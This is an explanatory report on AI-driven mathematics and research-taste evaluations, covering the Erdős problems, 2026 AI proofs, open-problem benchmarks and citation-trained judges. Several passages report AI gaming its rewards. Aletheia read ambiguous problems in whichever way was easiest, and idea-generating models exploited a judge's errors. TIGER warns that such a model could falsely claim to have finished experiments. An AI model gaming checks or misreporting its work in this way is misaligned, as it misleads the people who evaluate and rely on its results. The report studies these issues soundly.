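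AI summaries could also save readers time, but Kuhle shows they are risky when one AI system has influenced much of the literature. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, a summary of the majority view is reliable only if fewer than 37.5% of papers copy their answers from the same AI. Above that, the summary will repeat the AI's mistakes. An AI filter for importance could have a similar problem, because it might overrate the same ideas as the AI that wrote the papers.

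### Paying for something other than a count

Developers can reward only solutions to problems that people already want solved, rather than counting every verified result. But a researcher that gets the same reward for every problem will start with the easiest ones.

University committees with hundreds of applications to read are likely to count publications, even though universities did not set out to reward the count alone. A company with thousands of AI-generated results to assess might likewise count the verified ones, even if it did not intend to.

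The model gives some reason for optimism. The reward for a central result has to be more than 180 times that for a peripheral one to attract the weaker researcher, but only five times to attract the stronger one. A crude score that separates important questions from minor ones might therefore be enough for a capable system, provided the system cannot find and exploit the score's mistakes. The developer could also have experts audit a few of the most highly rewarded results. In the example with mislabelled questions, all of those results would be peripheral, so an expert who could recognise peripheral work would discover the problem after reading a few.

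## What has machine-checked mathematics shown about correct results and important ones?

An expert who audits an automated researcher's work usually has to judge both whether each result is true and whether it matters. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do nearly all the work of checking truth, which makes mathematics the clearest place to compare correct results with important ones. It also offers many results to compare, because in the year to November 2026 AI systems went from solving forgotten puzzles to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

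### What was left of 700 open problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe the results. One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and a third makes repairs, until the checking part approves a solution or the agent runs out of attempts. It writes in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean, so mathematicians graded the answers by hand. The grading is still useful here because it treats correctness separately from everything else:

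| Stage | Number left | What the stage tested |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker approved | 212 | Correctness, as judged by the AI |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | Whether the question and answer were clear enough to grade |
| Answers that were correct on some reading of the problem | 63 | Correctness |
| Answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 | Statement fidelity |
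| New answers | 4 | Novelty |
| New answers of more than "negligible novelty" | 1 | Significance |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were mathematically empty because Aletheia had interpreted the problems in ways Erdős did not intend. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest set of points with some property but doesn't say that the set must contain at least one point. The empty set is then a correct answer, and Lean would accept it if the formal statement had the same omission. Feng and colleagues noticed that Aletheia tended to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer. These 50 answers are failures of fidelity, so they don't show whether the problems Erdős had in mind were important.

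The other 13 answers addressed the intended problems, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of those solutions there and rediscovered the other four. The paper's text also lists one of the rediscovered solutions, for problem #935, among the new answers, which probably explains why *From Solvers to Research* counts only eight old solutions. Of the four new answers, two settled a whole problem and two settled one part of a problem.

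Some of these problems had stayed open only because hardly anyone was working on them. A 1981 paper had answered problem #1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors knowing Erdős had asked the question. Problem #397 was nearly identical to one on a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Feng and colleagues conclude that many open Erdős problems were obscure rather than difficult.

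To describe how much an AI result matters, they propose a scale with five levels:

| Level | Name | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Something suitable for an Olympiad or a PhD student's exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | A new result that falls short of a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | A result that a respectable research journal would publish |
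| 3 | Major advance | A result fit for one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | A result that will influence a generation |

Feng and colleagues rated three of Aletheia's new answers level 0 and the fourth, to problem #1051, level 1. None would have made a research paper by itself, although Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalised the answer to #1051 and published a paper about it. Most of the raters had worked on Aletheia and had no obvious reason to underrate it, so the low ratings are believable.

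Feng and colleagues say that a proof checker or a non-mathematician may be able to confirm that a solution is correct, but only experts in the problem's area can judge its significance. They tried to avoid disputes by making the levels of their scale very broad, and did not test whether such experts agree. Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones, so the scale can separate an exercise from a research paper but can't help anyone choose between two papers within Level 2.

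### AI has also solved problems that mathematicians cared about

Anyone who had seen only these results could reasonably have concluded that AI produces peripheral mathematics. By the end of 2026, that was clearly wrong. In a survey of the year's progress, Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, includes these results, all of which came from AI systems or from mathematicians working closely with them:

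| Month in 2026 | Result | Why it mattered, or how much |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | A famous problem, which fell to a new method |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | A famous conjecture, but experts mostly care about two dimensions |
| August | Construction of a "non-sofic" group | A central open question in group theory |
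| September | Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Less interesting than blow-up without a force |
| November | Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | The version that mathematicians most wanted to settle |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | On both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's |

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture says the number is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs would grow barely faster than *n*. An OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than this allows. Nine mathematicians then checked and explained the argument. According to Liu, many mathematicians thought the method was new enough for a top journal. It also does well by Hardy's standard,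 because it connects a simple question about points with ideas from a distant part of mathematics.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers was also impressed by OpenAI's results in August. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he considered the existence of a non-sofic group one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Another problem on OpenAI's list concerned how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, and he had not necessarily expected to live to see it solved. He noted that most of the celebrated AI results at the time were counterexamples, but added that AI could also prove difficult statements.

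A problem's fame is only a rough guide to its importance. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can be reversed everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a three-dimensional counterexample, and others confirmed it with a proof checker within a day. But the two-dimensional case, which most experts care about, is still open.

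The first Navier–Stokes result raised a similar question. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) describes it as a solution to one of the Clay Institute's seven problems. The problem's official wording does allow an outside force, but Liu says mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier and found it less interesting than the unforced one. Some of the world's best mathematicians had worded the problem carefully, yet an answer could still satisfy the wording without being the one people most wanted. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of the unforced version in November, but had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

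Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again with Claude, is important in a different way from the unit distance result. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. At one line per second without a break, reading the code would take more than six months. Mathematicians can immediately use the many theorems that depend on the Riemann hypothesis, because those theorems only require it to be true. Understanding *why* it is true will still take them a lot of work.

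### People had already chosen the targets

People had asked all six questions in the table, and called most of them important, long before an AI system worked on them. These results therefore show that AI mathematics is not always peripheral, but they don't test the earlier prediction about a researcher that chooses its own questions and gets the same reward for every verified answer.

The AI systems contributed some of the importance themselves, because a proof can be worth more than the answer it gives. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did this with another Erdős problem, #126, which concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from *n* different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that there are at least some constant times log *n* such primes. Erdős later asked for a proof that their number grows faster than log *n*. Astra proved that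 it grows at least as fast as √*n*. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 14 and √*n* is 1,000, so this is far stronger than Erdős requested.

Some of the most important goals in mathematics are hard to state as a list of problems. The Langlands program is a network of conjectures that connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release a watershed, but says it made very little progress on the program's general problems. He adds that even solving every problem in the program would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

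Mathematicians also do important work before there is a statement to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his theorems that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. A proof checker has nothing to check until somebody has done this work. The philosopher Toby Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can ask the right questions, partly because there are no good benchmarks for it.

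### How importance gets into a benchmark

Benchmarks made of open problems are a more systematic way to measure AI than announcements of famous solutions, since a company can announce its successes and keep quiet about its failures. But somebody has to choose the problems. Three recent benchmarks do this in very different ways:

| Benchmark | Problems | How its makers dealt with importance |
|---|---|---|
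| OEIS Open | 492 | An AI model chose problems that seemed interesting but were not famous |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | One expert chose problems whose solutions would interest many mathematicians |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | Each problem has a rating, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough" |

The problems in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences such as the primes. Researchers at Google started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked the company's Gemini model to choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons.

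Adamczewski calls the significance of these conjectures uncertain. He tried to measure how much attention they had received, but could only count references to the sequences, and those references may have nothing to do with a particular conjecture. About 47% of the conjectures concern a sequence whose entry lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. The encyclopedia's volunteer editors reject contrived and uninteresting sequences, so the conjectures aren't random, but most have probably received little attention.

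*FrontierMath Erdős* relies on a person's judgement instead. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, picked the 65 problems he judged most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open there. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The benchmark states the 65 problems as 68 formal conjectures. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in importance.

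Both benchmarks require a proof in Lean, and some of the same AI models have attempted both:

| Model | Solved on a random 100 of the OEIS Open conjectures | Solved on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 0% |

The models could spend up to $200 on each OEIS conjecture and $300 on each Erdős problem, so a smaller budget does not explain the lower scores on the Erdős problems. Readers would therefore learn very little from a headline such as "AI solves 44% of open problems" unless they knew who chose the problems and how. But the gap does not show that important problems are harder in general, because Bloom also selected for difficulty and Gemini for ease of automated proof.

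The gap in cost is just as large. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the full OEIS set with a limit of $50 per attempt, an average of at most about $170 per solution, including failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of each solution to an Erdős problem at roughly $10,000. A developer who counted solved problems would therefore get around 60 times as many for the same money by choosing integer sequences over Erdős problems, the same incentive as in the earlier model of peripheral and central questions.

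Bloom describes his selection as "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which he and Erdős both liked. In a Sidon set, every pair of numbers has a different sum. He expects other mathematicians would choose differently but include many of the same favourites. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking a second expert to choose from the same 652 problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved five of the 68 conjectures. One of the five was the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, which says that a network of *n* points joined by more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges must contain every possible tree with *k* points. A tree is a connected network with no loops.

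Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the *n* points in every possible order, and each time count how many points share an edge with the first one. If the network has *m* edges, the counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. Astra then showed, by building up the tree step by step, that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the network, the total can't be more than (*k* − 2)*n*!. So if a tree is missing,

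$$2m(n-1)!\le (k-2)\,n!,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad m\le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

A network with more than a certain number of edges must contain every tree of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof of this result surprisingly short and elegant. They say it will take longer to understand Astra's proof of problem #571 and how it relates to earlier work. Bloom could judge in advance that both questions were worth answering, but he couldn't tell what mathematicians would learn from the proofs. Even a famous problem might need only a small change to a known method.

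FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Feng and colleagues list its published ratings, which are "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" and "breakthrough". Ratings like these improve on a single score because readers can see whether a model has solved ten minor problems or one major one. They also require the benchmark's makers to judge importance before they know which problems AI can solve.

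The benchmark includes only problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a program can test. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they don't qualify, however important they are. The tests can also be unreliable. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their tests might have missed correct solutions.

### When trivial theorems are useful together

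A large number of trivial theorems can sometimes be useful. *Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) describes a project to translate the OEIS into Lean. The project so far has formal definitions of more than 25,000 sequences and proofs of more than 1.6 million theorems about their values, about 64 per sequence. A typical theorem, that the powers of two include 2³ = 8, is by itself no more important than the 50-digit sum.

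Together, the theorems can help check whether a formal definition matches the sequence it is meant to describe. The encyclopedia defines each sequence in words and lists some of its values. If a formal definition produces all the listed values, it is probably a faithful translation. If a value differs, either the translation or the encyclopedia contains a mistake. Moreira and Stubbs hope that the library will remove ambiguities, correct errors and give researchers a way to test AI tools, but they have not yet measured how well it does any of this.

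Matching values can't prove that a definition is right. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of regions the lines can make is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. Someone who defined the sequence as the powers of two could prove five theorems confirming the first five values, and only a sixth would expose the mistake. If the first 60 values match, the next 60 are much less likely to reveal an error, so even here each additional theorem soon becomes less useful.

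The theorems in Sequencelib are useful because they are about sequences that people look up. The encyclopedia that lists these sequences has more than 12,000 citations, and its editors have already decided which sequences to include. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, also has maintainers who decide what belongs in it. Sequencelib began after some of them turned down a set of results about one sequence from a textbook. The results were correct, but the maintainers thought they belonged in a more specialised library.

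### Is solving problems the goal?

Mathematicians disagree about how much a solved problem is worth, even when the problem is famous. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

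Tao made a similar argument about proxies in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. If an AI system solves a famous problem and nobody explains the ideas or teaches them to students, the solution is still correct but is no longer good evidence that people understand more than before.

Gowers is also a Fields medallist, but he did not sign. He agrees that people can learn a lot from a problem even if they fail to solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between powers. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6.

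In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. He says that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems. He shares his own attitude with many mathematicians, and the declaration seems to describe it as wrong. If he is right that mathematicians want different things, they could agree completely about a proof and still disagree about how much it achieved.

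Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, has a different objection. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed, so he thinks verified AI proofs give them more to build on. If machines find the most celebrated problems easy, he would regard that as a discovery too.

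Mathematicians can build on the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone has understood 17 million lines of code, which supports Nguyen's point. But he also says that people should welcome the truths they find *useful*. Somebody still has to decide which truths are useful, because a proof checker can't do that.

The same post includes a reply from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too lenient with universities. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing papers when departments have counted papers for decades.

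Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, doubts that mathematicians have ever agreed on their goals. In practice, they have mostly rewarded one another for proving theorems and solving open problems. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) points out that both would be trivial to automate if they were the real goals. A computer could prove theorems endlessly by applying the rules of logic to the axioms. It could solve more open problems by first conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Nobody on either side of the argument wants this machine, so they must all value something besides the number of correct results.

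In March 2025, Litt bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August. He therefore can't be accused of underestimating AI to protect his profession.

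Litt (2026) thinks that universities now overvalue papers and solved conjectures. In *The End of Mathematics*, he imagines mathematicians building careers with a "slot machine for conjectures", by asking an AI system to pick a conjecture, solve it and check the answer. They would learn nothing, and hardly anyone would read the result. Some of this work would also be redundant. Three groups found very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. A second medical trial can make a result more certain, but a second proof of a theorem that Lean has already checked adds almost no certainty, so it is worth little unless it contains a different idea.

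In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. This would reward understanding more directly, but Lean can't check whether an explanation is good, so people would have to read each one. Litt also warns mathematicians against building their profession around whatever AI currently does badly, including exposition, because the models are improving much faster than universities can change.

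## Can AI systems learn to judge which research is worth doing?

A developer who can't write a reliable test of importance might still train an AI system to recognise it, much as young researchers learn by seeing which projects turn out well. The ability to judge which questions, ideas or experiments are worth pursuing is often called research taste. Computer scientists have been trying to give machines this ability since the 1970s, at first by writing down rules.

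### Rules for being interesting

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts and made conjectures about them. According to *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000), AM started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of up to 4,000 possible tasks, scored each for how interesting it looked, and did the highest-scoring one next. AM rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

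Some of AM's heuristics rated a concept by its own features, such as whether all its examples shared a rare property. But 33 of the 43 heuristics for judging concepts relied on how interesting something else was. One counted a concept as interesting if there were interesting conjectures about it, and another counted a conjecture as interesting if it was about a very interesting concept. Magnus found the same circularity in the idea that a truth is significant if it leads to other significant truths. Much of the interest AM assigned came from its user, who could mark a concept as important by naming it. Lenat admitted that AM's best runs needed a human developer.

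Lenat later wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM apparently failed because it could not find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. He also wrote that its early success had depended on a lucky fit between mathematics and the programming language LISP. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code, and the fit was so close that altering the code for one useful concept often produced another. When Lenat tried to invent new heuristics in the same way, the results were almost always useless or worse.

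In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton and his colleagues explain that his program, HR, scored a concept partly by the theorems and proofs that involved it. According to *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, the encyclopedia of integer sequences accepted 17 of the sequences HR invented. That is better evidence of some success than HR's own scores, because the decision to accept them was independent of the program.

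After comparing five such programs, Colton and colleagues identified six reasons to call a concept or conjecture interesting. It can be plausible, novel, surprising, widely applicable, simple enough to understand, or relevant to the user's task. A program using measures like these could reject the sum of two 50-digit numbers, which is novel but applies to only one pair of numbers. It might wrongly accept Hardy's example of numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, which is surprising and easy to state. Only the last reason depends on an aim from outside the program. The programs also had to score a concept as soon as they invented it, often long before anyone could know what it was useful for.

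*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment where AI systems can invent concepts and prove theorems. The researchers used it to look for ways to score interestingness automatically.

### A judge trained on citations

Another way to avoid writing rules is to learn from what scientists have cited. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as the number of citations it can expect to receive over all future years:

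$$\text{impact of }p=\mathbb{E}[c_1(p)]+\mathbb{E}[c_2(p)]+\mathbb{E}[c_3(p)]+\cdots$$

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* gets in year *t* after publication.

Tong and colleagues used citation counts to date, since future counts are not available. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

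They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and pick the one with more citations. The model earned a reward for each correct answer. This reward is verifiable in the usual sense, but it checks a prediction about citations.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps. A model scored a point only if it picked the right paper with the pair shown in each order, so guessing each time would score 25%. The most accurate judge, with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this special training, scored 81.6%. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Training therefore made a fairly small model about as good as a strong general one, but not clearly better.

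The judge also did well on tests it had not trained for:

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper had more citations (published up to 2024) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Which paper had more citations (published in 2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which paper had higher review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

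The judge is given only titles and abstracts, so it isn't just recognising famous authors. It also improved on pairs linked to the same computer scientist. It has therefore learned something about which work other researchers will notice.

The last row makes it harder to say that the judge has learned to recognise significance. Tong and colleagues note that the online score, from a company called Altmetric, measures attention, not scientific quality or benefit to society. A judge that had learned only what attracts attention would probably do well on all four tests, so the results fit that explanation as well as they fit good judgement.

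The training data also cover a much shorter period than the definition of impact. If the researchers count citations before anyone has noticed a sleeping beauty, they will label a paper that became popular sooner as the better one and reward the judge for choosing it, even if the sleeping beauty has far more impact by that definition. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the other biases in citations.

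### Writing ideas to please the judge

Tong and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper it writes a group of *G* ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for an idea is the share of these comparisons that it wins:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{number of other ideas that it beats}}{G-1}$$

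This reward is purely relative. If the model writes eight peripheral ideas, one that beats the other seven gets the full reward of 1, as the best of eight brilliant ideas would.

Three other language models then voted on whether the trained model's ideas had more potential impact than those it wrote before training. For the larger version of Scientific Thinker, the trained model's ideas won 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training using a small model with no citation training as the judge, the trained model's ideas won 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from training with a language model as the judge, and learning from citations added less.

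Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the main evaluation used AI judges, so the results cannot show whether Scientific Thinker learned to propose better research or only research that language models prefer. Strong optimisation against a judge makes the second possibility more likely, because a model can also raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who trained a similar system in *TIGER*, warn that a model could earn high rewards by polishing its descriptions, repackaging published work or claiming to have finished experiments that nobody has run. They had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before it was scored, and deducted points for faults such as unsupported claims. These precautions make some kinds of cheating harder, but the model that deducts the points can also make mistakes.

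### Agreeing with experienced researchers

An AI system could try to predict what experts think of a proposal instead of predicting citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

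At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had discussed the same proposals separately:

| How confident the researcher was | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
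|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. It was clearly better than chance only among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. This is still more encouraging than the result from the mock NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

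The final benchmark keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Agreement with other researchers was an estimated 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate partly combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%.

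This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes most of the hard cases. Of the 353 comparisons after discussion, only 65 (18%) came from a strongly confident researcher. Funders mostly need help choosing between proposals that seem about equally good, and the benchmark excludes these by design.

Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreement to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Those were errors, but 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and another 21% from different views about importance, tractability and novelty or how to combine them. A test is better without the misreadings, but one that also drops disagreements about importance leaves out part of what it is meant to measure.

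The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points. Almost all the other models were within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions, which suggests that it did very badly on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues think models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, even when instructed not to. This may be fairly easy to fix, since models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs when the researchers hid the question.

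Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some but not others. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked, which can raise a score without improving a model's understanding of the research.

Neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had much time for each proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each one, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and information.

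### Results from newer models

The newest models in the TASTE results are from the summer of 2026. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested later models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read a recent paper on language technology and proposed five small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. It then ranked the experiments and predicted their results. A separate AI system attempted all of them, including those the model had ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

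A major strength of this design is that it runs every experiment, since most tests of taste don't show how the rejected ideas would have turned out. The auditors and other AI judges rated 194 of 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The experiments that the models ranked first matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. However, Kanke found no evidence that the ranking worked better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. The models may still rank well, since a model may tend to write its best idea first. The study also covers only seven papers, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested. It gives some evidence that newer models can propose worthwhile experiments, but weaker evidence that they can pick out the best of their own ideas.

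### Good steps towards a fixed goal

AI systems look much better when somebody else sets the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, each with a numerical score for success. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

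Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same budget and the same AI coder. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem, using a measure called the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{chip hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{chip hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

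This is strong evidence that the best models now choose experiments well on problems like these. However, each problem had only about three experts, so the comparison is less demanding than "better than the best of 24 experts" might suggest. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much scores varied from one run to the next, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

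Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal does not measure whether a model can pick problems worth solving. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish selecting a problem from "tactical taste", which they describe as choosing how to climb the mountain.

A researcher needs both skills, because efficient work on a minor problem may still be worth little. Suppose an expert makes one unit of progress a day towards a goal where each unit is worth 10. An AI system that works 2.3 times as fast, but on a goal where each unit is worth 2, produces work worth 4.6 a day, compared with the expert's 10. The system's compute multiplier would not show this shortfall.

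Models can learn to choose good steps partly because a score after each experiment shows whether the last idea helped. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so that models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Real research is often more like this harder version, but the experts never attempted it, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with people when the goal is unclear.

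TasteVal also found that every component of the 540 AI submissions already existed in the literature in some form. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this finding should not count against AI systems in particular. Most of the best work from both groups combined known methods, which may be all that these problems required.

### Finding the topic but not the approach

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers gave AI agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how well the proposals matched papers that people in those fields published in 2026, and compared this with how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of the human level for the papers they cited and 18% for their ideas.

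The agents matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and research plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a direction into a specific approach, not finding the direction.

This is compatible with TasteVal, because agents there could try an approach, see the score and change course, while those in *IdeaTaste* had to write a plan without running anything. The models also differed, and several of those in *IdeaTaste* were small, inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent that finds the same problems as everyone else also hasn't necessarily found the important ones, and may only have learned what is fashionable.

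An agent's proposal might match no human paper because it contains an idea people missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, so most were probably weaker. But the reviewers may have overlooked the same things as others in their field. A reviewer in 1955 might well have given a low rating to Garfield's citation index, which attracted few citations for almost 50 years.

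### Learning one person's taste

If experts disagree about what matters, a system could learn what a particular researcher cares about instead of an average across researchers. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. Each chose between two proposals 15 times, and the system then predicted their choices on ten more pairs. It rated every proposal on six qualities, including novelty, importance and depth, and learned how much weight each researcher gave to each quality.

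The system scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more. A language model that read the researcher's 15 earlier choices scored 0.479. But the system already scored 0.680 before it learned anything about the individual, so nearly all of its success came from what it had learned about research in general. Learning about the individual added only 0.013, which is tiny for 70 test pairs. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so their tastes do differ, but 15 choices may be too few to learn much about one person's taste.

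Fan and colleagues also started from the citation-trained Scientific Judge. After the same personal training, it scored 0.644, which is slightly lower, but the sample is again very small.

Gu and colleagues collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and so did three AI models. The team then trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences. The table shows how often three of these models correctly predicted which of two ideas each person preferred:

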